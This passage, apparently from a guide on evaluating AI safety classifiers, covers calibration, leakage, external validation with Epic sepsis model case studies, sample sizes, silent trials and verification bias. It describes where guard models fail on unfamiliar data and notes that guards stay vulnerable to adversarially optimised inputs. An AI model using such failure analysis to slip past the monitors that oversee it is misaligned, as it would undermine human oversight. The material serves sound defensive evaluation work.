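ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |observed frequency in group g − average prediction in group g|

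where n_g is the number of items in group g and N is the total. An ECE of 0.13 means that predictions differ from observed frequencies by 13 percentage points on average. Studies of guard models often apply the formula to the model's confidence in its verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", and compare that with how often the verdict is right.

A pooled ECE can be very low even when the scores near the threshold are badly wrong. In the earlier example, classifier B gives all 590 flagged exchanges a probability of 90%, although only 90 are harmful. If it is perfectly calibrated on the other 999,410, its ECE is 0.0004, because the flagged exchanges make up so little of the total. The ratio of observed to predicted harm would reveal this problem, since 100 harmful exchanges were observed and 541 predicted. But it can miss other problems, because overestimates in one range of scores can cancel underestimates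 in another. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the calibration plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool.

For a safety classifier, a calibration plot needs enough labelled items around the probability threshold at which the system acts. If that threshold is 1%, the team needs about 10,000 labelled exchanges with scores close to 1% to find 100 harmful ones. Ten equal-width groups are too coarse, because predictions of 1% and 9% fall into the same group. Scores calibrated on a test set that is half harmful need correcting for the lower prevalence of harm in live traffic.

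### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the first broad study of guard model calibration, covered nine models on 12 public datasets. All nine had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%. WildGuard did best on prompt classification, with an average ECE of 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets. Most of the models were overconfident. On one test set, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts over 90% confidence.

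Later results are not clearly better. In *Safety-Flag*, four guard models (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis) had an average ECE of 0.13 on datasets that did not overlap with their documented training data, compared with 0.205 for six general-purpose language models. All four guards date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about newer ones. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 0.138 for the more recent Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, a new model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. LLaDA-Guard's developers ran this evaluation themselves. The studies use different datasets, so their figures do not establish a trend. Even so, an average error of 9 to 14 percentage points is far too large for a system meant to act at a 1% threshold.

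Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, report much lower figures for a task that sounds harder, predicting from the first ten tokens of a reply whether the whole reply will be unsafe. Their model's ECE was between 0.007 and 0.099 across nine combinations of dataset and language model, while Llama Guard 3's was between 0.23 and 0.42. The comparison favors ProbGuard because Llama Guard 3 was built to assess existing text, and because Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on forecasts from their own automated judge and scored every model against forecasts from the same judge.

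Overconfidence is easy to reduce with temperature scaling, in which the developer divides every log-odds score by one constant fitted on separate data. For the general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*, the best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9, which would lower a score of 99% to about 85% and 62% respectively. Scaling cut their ECE to between about a sixth and a third of its former value. It did not change the order of the items or any verdict at a threshold of 50%, but it would change verdicts at a threshold of 1%, because harmless items with scores below 1% would move up towards 50%. The team should therefore rescale the scores before it chooses the threshold, and freeze the constant with everything else.

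A classifier's calibration on familiar data may not hold on data from a new source. Majhi and colleagues built small classifiers that used word and character counts, including one type with a step to calibrate its probabilities. When they mixed all nine of their data sources at random, the best small classifier came within one percentage point of a much larger language model on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When they trained the small classifiers on four sources and tested them on the other five, every one scored below 0.43. About 97% of those test items were attacks, so flagging everything would have scored 0.98. The small classifiers labelled 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence, so a chain that passes only uncertain cases to a larger model would not have passed them on.

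### Leakage and shortcuts

Leakage happens when an input already contains the answer. Suppose a team trains and tests a classifier on complete chat transcripts in which the assistant refused most of the harmful requests. The classifier can learn that "I can't help with that" marks a harmful request, but it won't have that clue if it screens requests before the assistant replies. A sepsis model with antibiotic orders among its inputs has a similar fault, since doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection.

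Random splitting cannot reveal leakage, because the clue appears in both the training and test data. The team has to check whether each input would exist when the decision is made. It can also train a classifier on a suspicious input alone and see how well it performs. For example, one of Fomin's datasets contains over 10,000 attempts to extract a password, all with the same system prompt and all labelled malicious, so the system prompt alone reveals the label. Probes scored 99.5% on this dataset when trained on other examples from it and 79.4% when trained on none, although leakage may not explain the whole difference.

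A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has little to do with the harm. In the classic medical case, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two US hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

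Networks could also tell which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking images by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. To test whether relying on hospital system caused the drop in performance, Zech and colleagues changed the mix of images so that pneumonia was either equally common in both systems or ten times as common in one. The imbalance improved results on those two systems but not on the third. This is stronger evidence that the networks relied on hospital system than the drop alone, which could have had other causes.

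In toxicity classifiers, the shortcut was often a word for a group of people. Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a model trained on comments by Wikipedia editors. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the model learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. They exposed this with template sentences that differed only in the identity word. They reduced the problem by adding harmless text with the same words to the training data.

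The template test is still worth running. Both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence in *Safety-Flag* about coming out to one's parents. The mention of coming out may have triggered the flags, but Llama flagged 85% of all the harmless items, so it might have flagged the sentence whatever it was about. Only pairs of sentences that differ in the identity word can separate the two explanations. *Safety Reconstructed* gives examples in which a phrase unrelated to identity, "credit card details", also dominated guard models' verdicts, including on a request about a fictional character.

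Public collections of attack prompts have much the same weakness as the X-rays. Of the 17 datasets that Fomin held out in turn, 11 are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Always guessing the more common label in each prompt's dataset, without reading the prompts, would be right about 90% of the time. The probes were right 82% of the time on held-out datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the language model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy.

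This proves that the shortcut is available, but not that the probes depend on it. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts left the AUROC almost unchanged, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, also failed to close the gap. For now, teams can detect this kind of weakness more reliably than they can fix it, and the most promising response may be to collect harmful and harmless examples from the same sources.

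### What a pass permits

A classifier that meets the written requirements at this gate is ready to be tested, in exactly the form the team froze, on data its developer did not choose. It should not yet be used to block anyone or to decide which exchanges reviewers see. Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues (2018) call internal validation necessary but not sufficient, because it gives little or no information about how a model performs with other patients, clinicians and laboratories. Holding out whole sources partly addresses this problem for a safety classifier, but the developer still chose every source and usually wrote or commissioned the labels. If no source includes a language that the service's users speak, for instance, the tests at this gate cannot show how the classifier handles it.

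## Second gate: external validation on data the developer did not choose

In external validation, someone, preferably from another organisation, runs the frozen classifier on new data that the developer did not choose and compares the results with reference labels that the developer did not supply. Guard models, like clinical models, often do much worse on this test than on the developer's own.

### What can differ

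A test on a later period is the easiest to arrange. The team takes traffic from the months after the development data ended and checks whether new slang, news events or changes to the AI product have hurt performance. But the users, reviewers and policy are mostly the same, so the team will not notice a mistake that affects all the labels.

Ordinary content on another platform can look different from the content the classifier was built on. A classifier built on short consumer chats may never have seen a long computer program, and programmers often write about killing processes. Testing on another language or user group can reveal failures that barely affect the average. If 2% of users write in Tagalog, a classifier could miss everything harmful they write and lose only about two percentage points of overall sensitivity.

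In a test on independently written content, people who have not seen the training data write harmful and harmless examples using only the policy. A classifier that has learned the developer's phrasing instead of the policy will do badly on these examples. This test is especially useful for classifiers trained on artificial data, because a single language model may have written all the training examples.

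*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to state whether they are testing reproducibility or transportability. Reproducibility is performance in a population and setting similar to the one used for development, such as next month's traffic on the same service. Transportability is performance in a deliberately different population or setting, where some change in performance is normal. A classifier that performs poorly in Tagalog may still be fit for use in English, but its developer can't claim that it works for all users.

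### The steps of a study

Riley and colleagues divide an external validation study into five steps, beginning with a suitable dataset. Convenient datasets often don't match the people and setting the model is meant for. UK Biobank, a large medical research collection, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so validating a model on it leaves doubt about how well the model works for anyone younger or older. Whoever determines the outcome should not know the model's inputs. Reviewers of chat exchanges have to read the classifier's input to label it, but they can and should do so without seeing the classifier's score.

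Next, the researchers run the model exactly as its developer specified, without refitting it to the new data. If the model is available only through the developer's server, the researchers should record the version and confirm that it did not change during the study.

Evaluators then measure calibration and discrimination (how well the scores separate harmful from harmless items), overall and in important subgroups. Riley and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 patients. Its AUROC was 0.81, and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. But its calibration slope was only 0.72, because it overestimated risk for high-risk patients.

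In the fourth step, researchers check whether that matters for decisions by calculating net benefit at thresholds chosen beforehand. For the heart attack model it mostly did not matter, because doctors were likely to act at predicted risks of around 5% to 10%, where calibration was very good, and a patient with a true risk of 30% would probably get the same treatment as one with 40%. Finally, the researchers report everything, with confidence intervals and a calibration plot.

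### How many items the test needs

For a random sample of independent items, the number needed to estimate a rate r to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

| Measure | Expected value | Margin | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | ±3 points | 384 harmful |
| Sensitivity | 90% | ±1 point | 3,457 harmful |
| False-positive rate | 1% | ±0.2 points | 9,508 harmless |
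| False-positive rate | 0.05% | ±0.01 points | about 192,000 harmless |

If a classifier's measured sensitivity is 90% on only 100 harmful items, its true sensitivity could be as low as 84% or as high as 96%. A team that has set separate pass marks for ten categories of harm, and wants to measure sensitivity in each to within three percentage points, needs 384 harmful items per category, or 3,840 in total. Small samples also leave false-positive rates uncertain. A classifier that flags none of 1,000 harmless items could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.3%, six times classifier B's rate in the earlier example.

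Near-duplicates reduce the amount of information in a sample. Suppose the 384 harmful items are 38 ideas, each reworded about ten times, and the classifier tends to catch or miss all the versions of an idea. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the sample contains about as much information as 70 independent items, and the margin widens from three points to seven.

Collecting 192,000 harmless exchanges can be easier than collecting 384 harmful ones. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the team can draw 192,000 exchanges at random and have reviewers read only those the classifier flags. Classifier B would flag about 113, of which 96 would be harmless. The sample would contain about 19 harmful exchanges, too few to affect the false-positive rate noticeably. Finding 384 harmful exchanges in random traffic would mean labelling 3.84 million. Teams therefore collect harmful items in other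 ways, such as asking experts to write them or using past enforcement cases, and the measured sensitivity applies only to the kinds of harm they collected.

The AUROC needs fewer harmful items. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on Closed-Form Solutions for Estimating Sample Size*, work from a standard formula for its standard error (SE):

SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / [N² × φ(1 − φ)]

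Here C is the AUROC, N is the number of items and φ is the prevalence. To estimate an AUROC of 0.8 to within 0.05, a study needs 302 items if half are harmful and 4,252 if 1.8% are. By the same formula, it needs about 751,000 if one in 10,000 is harmful. The two larger samples each contain only about 75 harmful items, which would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points around a sensitivity of 90%. A study can therefore measure the AUROC fairly well and still leave a lot of doubt about the classifier's performance at its operating point.

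### The Epic Sepsis Model, version 1

Epic Systems, whose electronic health record software is used by more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital visits or stays) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although it was proprietary and there was little independent evidence about how well it worked.

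In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. They also looked at the alerts the model would raise at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommendations.

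| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Many correct alerts added nothing because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

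Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

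The inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders, an example of the leakage described earlier. A content classifier would have a similar problem if it used the number of user reports to predict which posts moderators would remove. It might predict removals very well and still be useless for finding harmful posts that nobody had reported.

Epic replied that the right threshold depends on who receives the alerts. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of the cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The two sides had measured different things. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting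 its analysis wrong, but thought that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

Studies at other hospitals found problems too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic and many were poor. The hospitals had switched the model on in December 2022, the year after the Michigan results came out.

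In Houston, the model's sensitivity for sepsis within six hours of an alert was 14.7%, and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted sepsis at any time during the visit, the same alerts had a sensitivity of about 42% and a positive predictive value of 31%. In these higher figures, alerts that came too late count as correct. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

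### Version 2: better, but different everywhere

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different kind of model, a large set of decision trees. Each health system can tune it to its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing-code labels with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they found the score cut-off at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

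| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same four systems and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. Epic's own figures for version 2, AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were also closer to the external results than its figures for version 1 had been.

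The cut-offs are the more worrying result. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14. The same score gave different sensitivity even at hospitals that had each tuned the model to their own patients. The AUROC was also a poor guide to how often alerts would be false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

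Even 60% is a generous estimate of the model's sensitivity. Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. A test of a safety classifier can overstate its performance in the same way by leaving out conversations too long for it to process.

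The study also provides no evidence about the untuned model, because all four systems had tuned it first. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, which would make the model look more accurate. This effect was probably small, because the overall rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2. Adoption still did not follow the evidence. By August 2025, before this study came out, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1.

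The result also depends on choices the testers make, such as how they define the outcome. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) recorded version 2's scores for 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing them to clinicians, then compared the scores with three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance. A safety classifier's results could vary as much between two reasonable definitions of harassment.

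Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they measured how well each hour's score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method is biased because it takes the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but from the whole stay for everyone else. In real use, nobody knows in advance which window applies.

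Safety classifiers that score a conversation repeatedly need the same care. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless conversations that are 40 messages long. A team that suspends accounts after any single flag therefore needs to measure the false-positive rate per conversation rather than per message.

### Guard models on unfamiliar data

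Guard models have no equivalent of the sepsis studies, in which outsiders tested one product on hundreds of thousands of real cases. The published evidence comes mostly from written or generated prompts, and the samples of new prompts are often small.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

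These accuracy figures are hard to compare because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, compared with about 800 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if its sensitivity stays the same. Young also gives each guard's overall results for harmful and harmless prompts separately, which allows a rough estimate of its sensitivity on each set. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but about a third of the harmful new ones, so its sensitivity did fall. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about one in five harmful prompts in both sets. Its accuracy fell by 26 points only because the new set had a smaller share of harmless prompts for it to get right.

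The guards that caught the most on public prompts lost the most sensitivity on the new ones, so a ranking based on public benchmarks could lead a team to choose the wrong guard. The size of the loss in practice is much less certain, because the margin of error for the new prompts is about eight points and Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to cause trouble, rather than sampling them from what a service receives.

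Guards' performance also varies a great deal between subjects. For *GUARDSET-X* (2025), Kang, Chen and colleagues collected more than 150 real policies from eight fields, including finance, law and education, and used language models to write over 100,000 examples that break or respect particular rules. They tested 19 guards. The table gives the sensitivity of five of them in some of the areas covered.

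| | Online communities | Finance | EU data protection law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52% | 49% | 25% | 8% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60% | 61% | 3% | 29% | 76% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 77% | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 87% | 86% | 88% | 55% | 90% |

Llama Guard got better at screening online communities from one version to the next, but much worse at recognising breaches of data protection law. An operator that upgraded because of the improvement would not have expected the decline. Some of these differences reflect what each developer wanted its guard to catch. A guard that ignores a category outside its own policy is not malfunctioning, but an operator that needs that category covered still has to find another guard.

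High sensitivity can also be misleading. WildGuard caught 90% of the harmful examples on data protection, but its F1 score there was 66%, which implies that only about 53% of its flags were right. The dataset pairs harmful examples with harmless ones, so flagging everything would be right about half the time, and WildGuard could barely tell the two apart on this subject.

A classifier can fail when the language and format of its inputs change. In one competition at PAN 2026, a set of shared tasks in text analysis, teams labelled an AI model's written reasoning as safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a classifier whose macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the organisers' test data. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the classes were equally common. The training examples had 40 to 56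 steps on average and were in one language, while the test examples averaged five steps and were in more than 15 languages.

Condrey blames a "validation illusion", in which testing on familiar data favours models that rely on features peculiar to that data. The results only partly support this. All four of Condrey's methods with a validation score did worse on the test, but the two that led in validation still led on the test, in reverse order. Validation was therefore more misleading about how good the classifiers were than about which to prefer. Condrey scored higher, at 0.66, with a system that relied mostly on the judgement of general-purpose language models instead of a trained classifier, and the winning team scored 0.75.

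### What the public comparisons can settle

Anyone choosing a guard today will probably look at a public comparison first. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers newer guards, such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. The company notes that there is no common standard for evaluating them. It ran every guard on the same 7,232 prompts and published the instructions it gave them, so outsiders can see what it did. It partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, but says it did the analysis independently.

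The comparison can rule out weak guards, but it can't show that a guard meets a strict limit on false positives. The largest of its three test sets, ToxicChat, has about 4,700 harmless prompts, so a guard with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would be expected to flag two or three of them. Even if a guard flagged none of them, that would only show that its rate was probably below 0.06%. XSTest, which was designed to catch needless refusals, has only 250 harmless prompts. The comparison also covers only users' prompts, although many guards screen the AI model's replies as well.

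All three test sets date from 2023 or 2024, so the developers of newer guards could have trained on them, deliberately or not. The Allen Institute for AI made one of the guards in the comparison, WildGuard, and one of the test sets, WildGuardTest. Even if it kept the test items out of the training data, it probably applied the same idea of harm to both, which gives its guard an advantage.

Proving that a guard was trained on the test items is difficult without access to its training data. Young suspects that some guards were, but accepts that the new prompts may have been harder or different in style. A better-controlled test would use new prompts that match the old ones in topic, style and difficulty. If a guard did well on the original prompts and badly on the matched ones, memorisation would be the likely reason. If the developer is willing, an outside tester can also search the training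 data for the test items and close variants.

A private test set avoids the problem only while it stays private. Every time a tester sends the items to a classifier on the developer's server, the developer could keep a copy. Testers can run the classifier on their own computers if the developer allows it, or get a written agreement that the developer will not store the items or train on them. They should also replace part of the set regularly.

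### Why a sample cannot stand in for an adversary

The sample-size formula assumes that future items will resemble the sample. This is often roughly true of patients, at least for a while, but a person trying to get past a classifier looks for whatever it misses and may change approach after each failure. A sensitivity of 90%, give or take three points, describes the harmful items that the testers collected, not the chance of stopping a determined person, who can try many times and needs only one success.

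A bigger sample only narrows the margin of error around a wrong estimate, because it still leaves out the attempts that matter most, which nobody has made yet. A recent sample of real misuse has the same limitation, since the people in it were adapting to the previous classifier. Kang and colleagues found that all 19 of their guards remained vulnerable to inputs optimised against them.

The developer therefore needs a second kind of evidence, from experts who try to defeat the classifier as a capable adversary would. Their findings should not go into the sensitivity figure. If the experts find 50 ways past a classifier, adding those to 384 ordinary harmful items produces a percentage that depends mainly on how long the experts searched. A useful report states how skilled the experts were, what they knew about the system, how much time they had, how serious their worst result was and how much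 effort it took to produce.

When testers fail to find a weakness, that is also evidence that the classifier is robust, but only against people with similar skill and resources. A week of testing by two generalists provides little reassurance about a classifier meant to stop specialists who can spend months trying to defeat it. Changing the classifier may change the result, so a new version needs new adversarial testing as well as a new sample.

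Expert attacks and random samples cannot replace each other as evidence. Experts who spend a month attacking a classifier learn almost nothing about how often it blocks legitimate requests from nurses, which a random sample can measure very precisely. Sensitivity to ordinary misuse also still matters a lot, because most people who misuse a service are not experts.

### Should local testing replace external validation?

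Some researchers think medicine relies too heavily on external validation. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, point out that it is often the last test before deployment, although it was never meant to prove that a model is useful. Researchers tend to use whatever datasets are available. A good result on one or two of them is then used to claim that the model works in general, and hospitals with quite different patients buy the model.

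They argue that some models should not work equally well everywhere. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital depends on how each hospital treats and discharges people. Equal performance in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would be a reason for suspicion.

Their alternative is recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own past data, run it silently on current patients, adjust it if necessary, and retest it at intervals for as long as it was in use. In a longer version of the argument, *All models are local* (2023), Youssef and colleagues say that external validation may not even be necessary. They cite Epic's decision to tune version 2 to each hospital as a sign that the idea of one model for everybody is losing support.

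The results for version 2 support much of this. Michigan could not have learned from any external study that it should use a cut-off of 14, and if it had relied on the average of the other three, it would have chosen about 34. Riley and colleagues agree that a model is never completely validated, because its performance can change between settings and over time. But they conclude that external validation should continue throughout a model's life, whereas Youssef and colleagues would replace it.

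The two tests serve different purposes, which resolves much of the disagreement. A local test shows whether the model currently works at a given hospital, while an external test shows whether it works anywhere outside its developer's own data, which a hospital needs to know before spending money on a local trial. An external test can also reveal faults that a local test would repeat. For example, a hospital that checked version 1 against its own billing codes, with the clinician's first action as the start of sepsis, might well have reproduced Epic's good results. The Michigan researchers found the problem because they questioned the labels, and testing at a new site would not have been enough on its own.

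Local tuning also makes evidence about other hospitals' versions of the model less relevant, because each hospital that adjusts the model ends up with a slightly different one.

A small service can measure a safety classifier's false-positive rate on its own traffic, but for sensitivity it has to rely largely on tests that others have run on harmful items pooled from many sources. A service with 10,000 exchanges a day, one of them harmful, would need less than three weeks to collect the 192,000 exchanges required to measure a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Collecting the 384 harmful exchanges required to measure sensitivity would take more than a year, even if the service could recognise every one, and by then its supplier would have replaced the classifier several times.

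## Silent trial: live traffic and the harmful items that were missed

In a silent trial, which software engineers call shadow deployment, the frozen classifier scores live traffic, but nobody acts on the scores. The service's existing safeguards stay in place, and reviewers later label a sample of the exchanges. The trial can reveal a bad classifier before it blocks any users. Measuring how much harm the classifier misses is much harder, because in the example service the misses are scattered among almost a million exchanges a day that nobody has a reason to read.

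### What stored data cannot show

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a held-back part of the development data. When the researchers ran it on new patients for five months, hiding the predictions from clinicians, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged all 523 sets of images.

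The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the development data and had a different mix of left and right kidney problems. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the development images were JPEGs and many of the new ones had never been saved in that format. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model with the new data included. Because they had used the first silent trial to repair the model, they needed a second one, in which the AUROC was 0.91.

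Smaller losses seem to be common. *DEPLOYR* describes silent trials of 12 models for laboratory tests, whose AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on stored data. One possible reason is that some information in the hospital's data warehouse was not available at the moment of prediction. A chat service would have a similar fault if its software shortened long conversations before passing them to the classifier, or treated an empty output as "safe". Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can make a working classifier ineffective, and they recommend testing the whole system.

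Live traffic also shows how many flags to expect. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. For a service with a million exchanges a day, staffing based on WildChat would have allowed for 1,000 flags, when the actual number would have been 730 or 380. Too high an estimate is the more convenient error, but the estimate could as easily have been too low.

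Planning requires more than the daily total of flags. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke University's health innovation institute counts alerts per shift and the time each one takes to evaluate. Classifier B's 590 flags take about ten hours to review on an average day, but most of a day's flags might arrive in one evening after a news event. Delay also matters, because a classifier that takes four seconds at busy times cannot block a reply that the user has already read.

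Counting and timing flags requires no reference labels, but measuring accuracy does. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against ground truth for the patients on site.

### Misses stay invisible if reviewers read only the flags

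Some clinical models predict outcomes that become known without anyone looking for them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial of a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital. The trial covered 1,052 admissions, and the correct answer for each patient was known once they went home. But when a safety classifier misses a harmful chat, usually nothing that happens later reveals the mistake.

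The easiest way to label a silent trial of a safety classifier is to read only the flagged exchanges. Reviewers who did this for classifier B would confirm 90 of its 590 flags as harmful, giving a sound positive predictive value of 15%. But they would not see any harmful exchanges that B had missed, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive check.

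*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five missed cancers represent about 50. Three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had one, so the 50 detected cancers represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

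This correction needs a representative sample of negatives. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analyse a prostate cancer study in which 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, because separate software had detected a lesion on his scan. The usual correction uses his result to represent the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat the recommendation that studies give the definitive test to a random sample of people who test negative.

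Suppose the service follows that advice. Reviewers label a random 10,000 of the 999,410 exchanges that B did not flag, and find nothing harmful. This does not mean that B missed nothing. If a share r of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance that n random ones include no harmful exchange is

(1 − r)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials that observe no cases of a side effect. Here the upper limit on r is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which allows for up to about 300 misses. B's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 90/(90 + 300), or 23%.

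| Harmful exchanges B missed | Sensitivity | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 47% | 37% |
| 300 | 23% | 5% |

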